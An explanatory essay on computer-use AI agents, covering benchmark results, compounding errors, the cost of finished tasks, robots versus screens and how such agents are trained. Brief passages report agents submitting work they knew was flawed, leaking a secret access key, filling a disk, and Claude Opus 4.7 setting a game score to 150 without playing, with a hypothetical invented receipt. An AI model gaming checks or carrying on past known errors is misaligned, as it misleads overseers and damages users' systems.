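The agents could easily have corrected many of these mistakes by checking their work against the instructions before submitting it. But they often treated a successful submission as proof that the contents were right, and sometimes they noticed a problem and carried on anyway. All the models XLANG Lab examined spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and fixing errors.

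Other tasks were hard because the screen changed before the agent could act. On a travel site, the agent has to close an advertisement that keeps moving around the screen. It finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. A person would barely notice the difficulty. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Shortening a task therefore isn't enough to make it suitable for an agent.

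Even a completed task may have harmful side effects. One agent published a software project that still contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which led to the disk filling up. The benchmark records such problems in a separate safety report, so an agent can get full marks for a task while doing damage that an employer would care about.

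XLANG Lab studied models from the first half of 2026, and newer models probably make these mistakes less often. Opus 5 could hardly have reached even the lower of its two scores if it made them as often as the older models did.

### How small errors add up

Occasional wrong steps, which already matter over the thirty steps of a short expense report, matter far more in tasks of this length. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs an error, its probability P of completing n steps, each with reliability p, is

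P = pⁿ

When Opus 4.7 took one action at a time, it used an average of 318 steps per task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 318 steps without a mistake only about 4% of the time (0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04). At 99.9%, it would succeed about 73% of the time. This difference would be hard to see in a short demonstration, since even the less reliable agent makes only about one mistake per hundred steps. To succeed 90% of the time, an agent could make only about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

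Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks in this set-up, which would correspond to a reliability of about 99.4% per step. This is only a rough illustration, because neither assumption holds for real agents.

First, they can repair some errors, as with the decimal comma in the taxi fare. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and corrects 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of success rises from 4% to about 73%, ignoring the extra steps that the corrections take. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in accuracy, yet the agents spent surprisingly little effort on it.

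Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads an account code early on may enter the wrong code on all thirty lines of a report, so one misunderstanding produces thirty wrong steps. If errors cluster, more runs will be error-free than the formula predicts from the same average reliability. The formula also leaves out steps the agent should have taken but didn't. If the agent fails to open the new email, the claim will be wrong even if every click is correct.

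An average completion rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. An agent that always finishes the same fifth of the tasks has a completion rate of 20%, and an agent with a one-in-five chance on each task also averages 20%. The first is much more useful because its supervisor can learn which tasks to give it. Distinguishing the two requires repeated runs, but most of the verified scores for the original OSWorld come from one run.

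### The Remote Labor Index

OSWorld 2.0 mainly tests whether agents can operate software. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether an agent can deliver a complete freelance project. The agent may use any method, such as using the screen, writing code or generating images, so the results don't measure screen control alone.

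The 240 projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* come from experienced freelancers on Upwork. They include 3D models, floor plans, animations, sound editing, data analysis and web applications. Each has a written brief, the client's files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all 240 cost about $144,000 in total.

Three human judges compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. This standard is demanding, since a second freelancer with the same brief might not always match the first.

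When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5's rate as 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

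Part of this rise may come from better test conditions. For the three newer models, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and provided more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, so that the first agent could revise it. The original tests had a smaller budget and no critic. The rise therefore measures how much the best available system has improved, without isolating the models' contribution.

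The remaining failures are often obvious to a professional. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model to discover this. Human judges accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, but when the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it accepted 17.9%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how good the newest ones were. Such overstatement is less of a concern for OSWorld 2.0, because scripts check most of the result.

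The agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, whereas in OSWorld 2.0 it fell to zero. The kind of work probably explains the difference. A detailed illustration may take an artist many hours and a model a few minutes, while the agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do quickly. An expense claim, by contrast, gets longer because it has more receipts, rules and messages to keep consistent, and agents lose track of these.

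The index covers only part of digital work. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client and gives the agent a finished brief, so it doesn't test whether the agent can find out what a client wants, as a freelancer must. It also has much more design and media work than clerical work, which makes it a poor guide to how well an agent would handle expense reports. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two similar benchmarks. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to go along with practical usefulness, but they consider the tasks too clearly defined and self-contained to show that AI can take over a whole profession.

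### Is computer use solved?

In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026) argued on 6 September that the problem of getting AI to use a computer is mostly solved. Furze, an author and consultant who writes about AI in education, based this on the new Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra models and on his own work. He regularly has Claude manage parts of his website, update course materials and do administrative jobs in his browser. He also uses Claude Code, which works largely through typed commands, so not all of his success with agents comes from agents using the screen.

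In June, XLANG Lab concluded that agents were still far from professional-level computer use, since the best model completed only about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. That figure is now out of date, as it predates Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Astra. But newer evidence from Snorkel AI, which tests finished professional work, supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, the best scores on its tests were 21.2% on general workplace tasks, 25.1% on financial workflows and 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets. Astra, one of the two models that had convinced Furze, achieved the last of these scores. These tests don't isolate screen control, so an agent may fail them even if it controls the screen perfectly.

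The two sides are largely describing different work. Furze gives an agent jobs he knows well, on his own website, and can fix its mistakes. The 86% on the original OSWorld supports him on short tasks. On long tasks that someone hands over and expects to get back finished, the agent with the best published result still fails more than half the time. Opus 5 had a partial score of 77.67% and fully completed 44.33% of tasks, so it must have averaged about 60% on the tasks it didn't finish, which means those failures were not mostly near misses. In a task with 27 equal checkpoints, a score of 60% would leave about eleven things for a person to find and correct.

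## How much cheaper is it to act on a screen than in the physical world?

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its attempts are cheap enough. Karpathy expects them to be cheap because he estimates that flipping bits costs about a thousandth as much as moving atoms. According to *The End of Coding*, an unofficial summary of his March 2026 interview, he predicted that the digital world would change first, then the sensors and motors that connect it to the physical world, and finally physical work. *No Priors*, another unofficial summary, attributes his caution about robots to his experience with self-driving cars. These claims include no actual prices, so we have to break the estimate into parts to test it.

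### The parts of the estimate

A click costs practically nothing, but an agent also has to decide where to click. When Claude Opus 4.7 took one action at a time on the long office tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0*, it averaged 318 actions and about $35.80 per task, or 11 cents per action. MiniMax M3, a much weaker model, cost less than a cent per action. A warehouse worker who earns $20 an hour and moves an item every ten seconds costs about 6 cents per item. Having a leading model choose each change therefore removes the thousandfold cost advantage that changing a stored number may have over lifting a box.

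Copying a robot costs far more than a thousand times as much as copying a software agent. A firm can add a second agent by running the same software again, but it needs another physical body to add a second robot. Software agents can also make repeated work cheaper by reusing saved solutions. According to *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), by the start-up Simular, its agent Sai saves its solution to a new task as code and replays it, so the hundredth invoice costs less to process than the first. Simular is making this claim about its own product, and saved code can fail when a website changes.

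Failures on a screen are easy to undo in a test. OSWorld 2.0 runs on private copies of websites, so a botched expense claim disappears when the next attempt starts. If a robot drops a jar of sauce, someone has to clean the floor and fetch another jar. The digital advantage shrinks in real use, because an employee's expense system is live and she can't recall an email that a client has already read.

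Running attempts in parallel is also cheaper on a screen. XLANG Lab used many cloud computers at once, and an employer could rent a thousand for an afternoon. Doing the same in the physical world would require a thousand robots and somewhere for them to work. In a live office, though, parallel attempts can interfere with each other. Ten agents can safely draft the same expense report, but if all ten submit it, the finance department receives nine duplicates.

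Hardware costs are easier to compare. XLANG Lab's standard machine, an Amazon t3.2xlarge, rents for about 33 cents an hour. The robot maker 1X opened orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. At 160 working hours a month, the subscription comes to about $3.10 an hour, roughly nine times the price of the cloud computer. Repairs would widen the gap, since joints wear out and batteries age.

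Acting on a screen has the weakest advantage over acting physically when it comes to mistakes. A bank transfer to the wrong account may be as hard to undo as a broken vase, and far more expensive. The worst physical accidents are still worse than most office errors, because robots can injure people. But a dropped vase is a single accident, whereas copies of an agent tend to share its misunderstandings. If one copy misreads an account code, a thousand copies may do the same on a thousand reports.

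### The price of a finished task

These ratios are so different that the price of a finished piece of work is a better test than any of them. Steel puts the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its medium reasoning setting, through all 108 tasks at about $1,550. Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page lists $14.40 per task for the same set-up and 9.3% full completion, which is ten tasks. Dividing the cost of an attempt, c, by the share of tasks completed, p, gives the cost of each finished task:

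c / p = $14.40 / 0.093 ≈ $155

A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to do one of these tasks. If an hour of that person's time costs the employer $40, the task costs $64, less than half of what it costs with Sonnet.

The comparison also shows whether letting the agent try first saves money. Suppose the agent costs c per attempt and finishes a share p of the tasks, and a person does the rest at a cost of h each. The average cost per task is then c + (1 − p)h, which is lower than h only if c / p is lower than h. With Sonnet, the employer would pay about $72 per task, instead of $64 for a person alone.

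Newer agents reverse this result, if the published figures are right. In the most recent cost figures available, from 2 October 2026, Simular reported that Sai cost an average of $14.34 per task and fully completed 41.7% of tasks on OSWorld 2.1, a later release of the benchmark. That is about $34 per completed task, roughly half the cost of the person. Simular ran the test itself and helped create the benchmark.

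Costs for the newest models from the large developers are harder to find, and Snorkel AI's page has none. Simular puts the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol at $26.62 per attempt and its full completion rate at 23.14%, which comes to $115 per finished task. It puts Claude Opus 5 at $23.70 per attempt but gives no completion rate. At 31.43%, the lower of Snorkel AI's two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort, a finished task would cost about $75. This is a rough estimate because the cost and completion rate come from different runs.

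The way an agent works can matter more than the model it uses. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set-up that works mainly through code and passes a job to a separate screen-operating agent only when it has to, which happened in 28 of the 108 tasks. Avoiding the screen cut the cost from about $72 to $7.80 per attempt, and full completion rose from 20.6% to 26.9%. The agent still needed the screen, because a version without access to it had a partial score of 45.9%, compared with 54.8% for the ordinary screen-based agent.

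| Agent | Cost per attempt | Full completion | Cost per finished task | Hourly labour cost at which a person costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, screen-based | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $220 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $123 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | $115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | $14.40 | 9.3% | $155 | $97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $26.62 | 23.1% | $115 | $72 |
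| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $33 |
| Sai, on OSWorld 2.1 | $14.34 | 41.7% | $34 | $21 |
| StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 | $7.80 | 26.9% | $29 | $18 |

The last column divides the cost of a finished task by 1.6 hours, which makes the agents look cheaper than they are. In XLANG Lab's runs, they finished short tasks far more often than long ones, so a person would probably have needed less than 1.6 hours for the tasks the agents finished. If a person needed 45 minutes, the work would cost $30, and Sai would no longer be cheaper.

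Cost per finished task also leaves out the cost of checking which tasks were finished. At $52 per finished task, MiniMax M3 appears cheaper than the person, but it finished only five of 108 tasks, and someone would have to find those five. An automatic check may not be enough. Yang and colleagues added a checker that inspected the saved work, and it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it checked, mostly because it failed to detect that a value was wrong. *Work Agents* (2026) separates the cost of running a task, the value of the work, and the return after human oversight. The figures here cover only the cost of running the task, and review would add to it.

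Short tasks are much cheaper. In tests published by Stagehand (2026), a browser-automation tool, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 83% of the time, took about three minutes per task and cost about 45 cents. Each success therefore cost about 54 cents, less than the employee earns in a minute at $40 an hour. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 72% of the time at 3 cents per task. For entering a single taxi fare, the agent's fee is so small that the employee will care more about the time spent giving the instruction and checking the amount.

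### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper tasks

Developers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. A screenshot also counts as a number of tokens. The cost of a finished task depends on three things:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share completed

If the price per token halves but the agent uses three times as many tokens, an attempt costs 50% more. Developers have good reason to use more tokens, because longer reasoning and extra checks can raise the completion rate. In XLANG Lab's results, Opus 4.8 produced about 50% more tokens than Opus 4.7 and cost more than twice as much per attempt, but its completion rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher. Near the top of the range, each additional percentage point required roughly 25,000 to 30,000 more output tokens per task.

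Letting an agent take more steps can raise the bill while finishing few or no extra tasks. According to Snorkel AI's page, Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort finished nine tasks for $990 with a limit of 300 steps. Raising the limit to 500 cost another $560 and produced one more finished task. GPT-5.5 finished 14 tasks for $1,880 with a limit of 150 steps. With a limit of 300, it still finished 14, but the bill rose by $870 to $2,750 because the additional steps went into tasks it never completed.

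Output tokens are only part of the cost, because the model also processes the instructions, history and screenshots at each step. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 with 85% fewer output tokens. But an attempt with Sol was only about 63% cheaper, based on Simular's cost for Sol and XLANG Lab's for Opus 4.8. The StateAct set-up reduced cost by more than output, with cost falling 89% and output 55%. Much of that saving must have come from something other than the reduced output, probably from sending the model fewer screenshots.

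So far, agents have cut the cost of finished work more reliably by failing less often or taking fewer steps. GPT-5.6 Sol cost slightly more per attempt than GPT-5.5 but about 40% less per finished task, because it completed more tasks. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let Opus 5 choose between code, the accessibility list and the screen. It could also send several actions at once and receive a short summary of the changes instead of a new screenshot after each action. The share of tasks it fully completed rose from 31.43% to 35.19% and the cost per attempt fell by 20%, so a finished task cost about 29% less.

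### Robots as tools

Physical action isn't always slow or expensive. The newsletter *The Coming (Robots) Wave* describes Carbon Robotics' LaserWeeder, a farm machine that kills 5,000 weeds a minute with lasers. Opus 4.7 needed 318 actions for one office task, and the LaserWeeder kills that many weeds in about four seconds. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses. They are mostly carts that slide under shelves and fixed arms that repeat one movement, and none is humanoid.

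These machines are cheap to use because they do one thing, like the scripts that enter ten thousand identical invoices. General-purpose systems are expensive both on a screen and in the physical world. A machine that can weed a field, unload a dishwasher and pick up a child's toys has to recognize each object and decide what to do with it, just as a computer-use agent has to interpret a form it has never seen. Some of the difference Karpathy attributes to bits and atoms is therefore a difference between flexible and specialized machines.

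But general robots are short of training data, a problem language models largely avoided because they could learn from text already on the internet. There was no comparable record of how hands grip, push and recover from a slip. Someone usually has to operate a robot to collect such examples, so the robot's speed limits how quickly they can be gathered. Knuhtsen, Patel and Eliahou Ontiveros (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, argue that modern AI methods have turned most of the obstacles in robotics into data problems. This is encouraging only if the data can be collected. Jang recalls in *Leaving 1X* (2026) that in 2022 most technologists and investors asked how anyone would ever gather enough. He thinks opinion has changed a lot since then and expects household robots to become common soon, but he spent those years leading AI at a company that sells them.

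In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Isola (2026) points out a way around part of the problem, which is that a language model can use a robot as it uses a calculator or a computer. The robot sends its sensor readings to the model, and the model sends back commands. Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have adapted to that type of body, which makes each deployment slow and deliberate. A model in the cloud could instead control any connected machine whose owner gives it access, without new motors or processors. Improving that model would improve all these robots at once.

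This would give robots some of software's advantage of being easy to copy, since one agent's abilities could spread to machines that people already own. Robots would still wear out and break, and each job would still need its own robot. Isola also accepts that robots controlled in this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, with slow reasoning, internet delays and doubtful reliability. He expects these limits to ease, citing recent demonstrations with models such as Fable and Astra. They may, but using a model to control a robot would also mean paying for each decision the model makes. If a model needed ten commands to pick up an item, and each cost 11 cents, as Opus 4.7's office actions did, picking up the item would cost $1.10, compared with 6 cents for the warehouse worker.

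### How much of the economy is digital?

The savings from acting on a screen also depend on how much work is digital. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy guessed that tasks someone could do from home make up 10–20% of the economy. He said that is still a market of a few trillion dollars in the United States alone.

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of working conditions to answer a similar question in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They ruled out occupations that require, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles, and concluded that 37% of American jobs can be done entirely at home. Those jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of wages. Wages are only about three-fifths of the American economy, so 46% of wages is about 28% of output, which is closer than 46% to the top of Karpathy's range.

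Working from home also differs from working through a screen. A therapist can see patients by video, but her work isn't just data entry, and her patients may not accept an agent in her place. A nurse can't work from home but spends part of each shift on electronic records. For this reason, Epoch AI's work on automating remote tasks looks at tasks within jobs. A count of tasks includes the nurse's records and the warehouse manager's expense reports, which a count of home-based jobs leaves out. But a task count can also mislead, because automating an hour of a nurse's typing doesn't eliminate her job.

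### Physical work as a limit

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model what happens when intelligence becomes cheap faster than physical work does. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector and combine the two in a standard production function. In simplified form, total output Y is

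Y = [aI^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where I is the amount of intelligence work, P is the amount of physical work, and a is the weight of intelligence in the economy. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If it is negative, they are complements, which means that each is of limited use without more of the other. A delivery firm with ten vans gains from better route planning, but even perfect planning won't let the vans carry an unlimited number of parcels.

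As an illustration, suppose a is 0.2, the top of Karpathy's range, ρ is −1, and I and P both start at 1. If intelligence work becomes ten times as abundant while physical work stays the same, output rises by 22%. If it becomes a thousand times as abundant, output rises by 25%, which is the limit. With a at 0.28, the limit is about 39%. Under these assumptions, whether digital action is ten times or a thousand times cheaper makes little difference to the economy as a whole.

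The result depends heavily on ρ. When ρ is 0.5, intelligence and physical work can readily replace each other, and a thousandfold increase in intelligence raises output about fifty-fold. Kording and Marinescu think the two are complements, because physical abilities let people affect the world and intelligence lets them do it well. That is plausible for vans and nurses over a few years, but less certain over decades, since cheap intelligence might lead to better machines or, as in Isola's account, make existing ones more useful. In the first example, doubling physical work would double the limit on output.

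In Kording and Marinescu's model, firms automate intelligence tasks first because the price of AI falls faster than that of physical equipment, and workers move towards physical jobs. In the main simulation, wages, which don't follow directly from output, rise at first and then fall as automation continues.

Patel described a similar bottleneck within a single job. If machines do 99% of the work and the rest requires a person with years of training, everything waits for that person, whose wages may rise until a machine can do the last 1% too. Karpathy called this an interesting question but didn't think it was happening in radiology, Patel's example. He was more interested in call centres, where the work is repetitive and entirely digital, though he thought some companies that replaced their staff with AI would later have to hire people back.

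## What are these agents trained on?

The simplest way to train an agent to use a computer would be reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and the rewards it gets strengthen or weaken the actions that led to them. OpenAI used this method in World of Bits, its early keyboard-and-mouse project. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Karpathy dated the project to around 2015, when neural networks were learning Atari games from scratch and many researchers were excited about reinforcement learning.

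The World of Bits agent had to do things like make a booking on a website. Many Atari games award points every few seconds, but a booking page gives no reward until the whole booking is right. Suppose a booking takes ten correct clicks and each page has a hundred things to click on. Random clicking then succeeds with probability

(1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

An agent that made a million attempts per second would need about three million years, on average, for its first success. The World of Bits agent also could not read or recognize a button at first, so it would have had to learn both from the same rare rewards. Karpathy said that brute force had worked for the board game Go and the video game Dota, at enormous expense. Rewards are far more common in Go, because one side wins every game, even when both players are unskilled.

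A model that has already learned from text and images is far more likely to succeed. If it picks the right element 80% of the time, it gets ten clicks in a row right about once in nine attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), which is often enough for rewards to be useful.

Pretraining on text and images doesn't produce a competent agent by itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model from Alibaba, found 88.8% of the targets in one version of the ScreenSpot grounding test but completed only 4.5% of the tasks in OSWorld. The internet has plenty of text about what a booking is, but few records of where people clicked to make one. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that public data on computer use, like data on robotics and video games, lacks these records of actions. Developers can get them from recordings of people at work, videos, practice in copies of real software, and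 possibly the people who supervise agents.

### Recorded demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task. The model receives the instruction, the screenshot and the earlier steps, and learns to predict what the person did next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, write the quantity that training reduces as

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | u, sₜ, hₜ)

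where u is the instruction, sₜ the screenshot, hₜ the history and aₜ the person's action. If the model gives the person's click a probability of 50%, that step adds 0.69 to the total. At 90% it adds only 0.11. The model therefore improves by making the person's choices more probable.

The best-documented collection of this kind is AgentNet, which XLANG Lab built with the Chinese company Moonshot AI and others. Students, crowd workers and annotation company staff installed a program that recorded their screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked on their own computers (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *OpenCUA*, 2025). The published set has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, across more than 140 programs and 190 websites.

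Raw recordings are not much use for training, because one task can contain thousands of tiny mouse movements and key presses. The software merges these into single actions, such as typing "23,40", and pairs each action with a screenshot taken beforehand. Just before someone clicks "Submit", the pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore use a frame from before the pointer began to move.

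A model trained only to copy the actions in about 27,000 recordings completed just 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. A recording shows that an employee chose "Travel, local", but not that she did so because the receipt came from a taxi. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a reason for each step and compare the screens before and after the step to find mistakes. They did not train the model to copy the mistaken steps, but the reasons written for later steps could mention the mistakes and explain how to recover. A model trained this way on a similar number of recordings completed 18.5% of the tasks.

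The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0% on the repaired version of the benchmark, compared with 5.0% for the general model it was based on. Demonstrations can't account for all of that increase, because the training also included general text and images, practice in locating things on the screen, and 8,000 runs that OpenAI's o3 model had produced with the help of a separate grounding model. Still, the improvement is large, and the researchers kept the recorded tasks separate from the test tasks.

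AgentNet took six months and cost only about $32,000, including the written reasons, or about $1.40 per task. That price depends on short tasks, and annotators completed roughly ten an hour. The long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. At $40 an hour, each recording would cost $64, and matching AgentNet's 22,625 tasks would cost about $1.4 million. A large AI company could afford this, but it would also have to find people who know the work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentNet's annotators did not always know the most efficient way to do a task.

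### Videos with the actions missing

YouTube has many tutorials that show how to use software. The videos show the screen changing but don't include a record of the clicks and keystrokes. An inverse dynamics model infers these from the frames before and after each action. If the Category box is empty in one frame and shows "Travel, local" in the next, somebody must have selected that option.

Inferring an action in this way is easier than choosing one. An agent has to decide what to do next without knowing how the screen will change, whereas an inverse dynamics model sees the result:

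agent: p(aₜ | u, sₜ, hₜ)

inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

An inverse dynamics model can learn from a fairly small set of recordings and then label a much larger set of videos. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on a small amount of labelled play from the video game Minecraft, used it to label a huge number of online videos, and trained agents on the result. These agents were the first reported to craft diamond tools, which can take a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

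Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to office software and other programs in *VideoAgentTrek*. They collected 55,000 videos, totaling about 10,000 hours, and discarded stretches where the presenter was only showing slides, using a program that detects the mouse pointer. One model found when each action took place, and another identified its details, such as the position of a click or the text typed. A version of GPT-5 then wrote a reason for each action, using what the narrator had said in the minute before and after. The system extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos, about 3.6 times as many steps as in AgentNet.

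Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified after training on this material and then on human demonstrations, compared with 9.3% after training on the demonstrations alone. Some of the increase appears to come from giving the agent more computation during the test. On a separate test that compares the agent's individual steps with a person's, the score rose from 64.1% to 69.3%.

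The videos helped, but they have not replaced demonstrations. The inverse dynamics model learned from recordings made with AgentNet's software. OpenCUA-7B, which started from the same Qwen model, completed about 28% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of 50 steps. It had much more training of other kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video, but it shows that a large supply of video doesn't make up for less training of other kinds.

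Lu and colleagues expected mistakes to remain in the labels on the tutorial videos, so they trained on the videos first and on the cleaner human recordings afterwards. About 36% of the videos were about operating systems and only 16% about office programs. A company's private expense system is unlikely to appear in any of them. Tutorial makers also tend to edit out their mistakes, which removes the examples of recovery that an agent needs to see.

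Liu and colleagues got more from existing recordings by first training a model on them without the instructions. They cut 18,000 AgentNet recordings into 320,000 pairs of successive screens. The model learned to infer the action between two screens, and to predict the second screen from the first screen and the action. For example, it learned to produce a picture of an open menu after a click on the Category box. When they then trained it on ordinary demonstrations, it scored 2.3 to 6.2 percentage points higher on a test of single steps than it did without this preparation. The largest gain came when the demonstrations were from Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, but the test used Windows and macOS. Some of that gain may come from the prepared model having already seen Windows and macOS screens. The test also didn't measure whether the agent would finish more tasks.

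### Practice in replica environments

Developers are using reinforcement learning again now that agents start from a capable model. An agent can't practise on a real expense system because it would submit thousands of false claims, so developers build copies of websites and programs that they can reset after every attempt. A script checks the final state, as in OSWorld, and the result becomes the reward.

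In one common method, the agent attempts the same task several times and the training program compares each reward with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If two of eight attempts succeed and each earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Training then strengthens the actions in the successful attempts, which score +0.75, and weakens those in the failures, which score −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing, which was the problem with World of Bits. If each attempt has a one-in-nine chance of success, at least one of the eight will succeed about 60% of the time.

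The method therefore needs many tasks that are difficult but not impossible for the agent. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 30,000 tasks with automatic checks. It combines 12 benchmarks for desktop computers, browsers and phones, and adds lightweight copies of OSWorld's desktop that run without a full virtual computer, at much lower cost. The same software runs the agent for testing and training, and supports 14 families of models. Zhou and colleagues report that both reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations through this software improved models with public weights. Practice on a copy of OSWorld's desktop may improve an agent's OSWorld score more than its ability to use an unfamiliar accounting program.

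Demonstrations show an agent how people do a task, but with reinforcement learning it can find methods that no person has shown it, and some of these will be undesirable. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score to 150 without playing. A script that checked only the score would have rewarded this, and training would have made such attempts more common. The same could happen if the script for an expense claim checked the total but not whether the agent had invented a receipt.

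Building the environments is also hard. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues described the engineering work required as a major obstacle to expanding reinforcement learning, and said demonstrations were still one of the main ways to train these agents. Long tasks add another difficulty, because a single reward after 300 steps doesn't show which step went wrong. A developer can give partial rewards at checkpoints, but has to write a check for each one. Much of the relevant knowledge in an office, such as whether a manager considers a dinner excessive, is hard to put into a script at all.

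### Learning from supervision

An employee who supervises an agent makes such judgments as part of her job. She marks an action as acceptable when she approves it, and provides a better action for that screen when she corrects it. When she takes over and does part of the task herself, she also records a short demonstration that starts mid-task. If developers could use all this data, her supervision would also improve the agent.

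In theory, this data should be especially valuable, because people who demonstrate a task usually do it well, so their recordings contain few of the situations that an agent gets into by mistake. For instance, someone used to decimal commas will type "23,40" into a form. If an agent types "23.40" instead, the form will show 2.340,00. The agent has no example of that screen, so it's more likely to make another mistake there.

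Let ε be the probability that the agent makes a mistake on a familiar screen, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, once the agent has made a mistake it never gets back to familiar ground, and every remaining step is wrong. A mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps, and the expected cost is at most

Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) ≈ εT²/2

This is a cost of order εT², which means that doubling the length of a task can quadruple the damage.

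In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains an agent on demonstrations and then lets it work. An expert supplies the right action for each screen the agent reached. The developer adds these examples to the demonstrations, trains the agent again and repeats the process. The agent learns what to do after its own mistakes, and its total error falls to order εT.

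For ε = 0.001 and T = 300, about the number of steps in a long office task, the two quantities are

εT² = 0.001 × 300² = 90

εT = 0.001 × 300 = 0.3

The first number overstates the worst case, which is about 41 wrong steps per task when calculated exactly. With either number, the difference is more than a hundredfold, and it comes from what happens after the first mistake. At this error rate, both agents complete about 74% of tasks without any mistake (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). In the other 26%, the agent that only copied may go wrong for the rest of the task, while the agent trained with DAgger usually makes one wrong step and recovers.

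Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, because a language model can often work out how to recover without having seen an example. But they still seem sensitive to small changes. Wang and colleagues ran one of their smaller models on OSWorld 16 times with the randomness in its choices switched off, from nearly identical starting states with differences as small as the date. It completed about 20% of the tasks on a single run, but about 39% at least once in 16 runs.

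DAgger's advantage also depends on mistakes being repairable. In its full form, the bound is of order uεT, where u is how much one mistake adds to the total loss even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent enters a wrong amount in a draft, u is perhaps the two or three steps needed to correct it. If the agent sends a confidential file to a client, no later action can undo the damage, so being good at recovering gives it little advantage.

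Ordinary supervision would provide far fewer labels than DAgger assumes. The expert in DAgger labels every screen in a run, but a supervisor who intervenes twice in a 300-step run leaves 298 steps unlabeled. Labeling them all would take her longer than doing the task herself. How often supervisors intervene depends on the product and on their experience with it.

### What Tesla's example shows

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Karpathy described Tesla's "data engine", a large-scale system for learning from use. Tesla trained a neural network, put it in cars and looked for situations where it did badly, usually rare ones that the training data hardly covered. The company then collected and labelled more examples of these situations, added them to the data and trained the network again. It repeated this cycle to improve the network step by step.

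Like DAgger, the data engine collects examples from the situations the system meets in use. The labels Karpathy talked about mostly recorded what was on the road, such as the positions of cars and lane markings. He did not describe the engine as learning from drivers who took the wheel. Tesla produced the labels afterwards. Networks too big to run in a car used a full minute of video from eight cameras to work out where everything had been. People also marked objects in the images, and Karpathy's labelling team grew from almost nobody to about a thousand.

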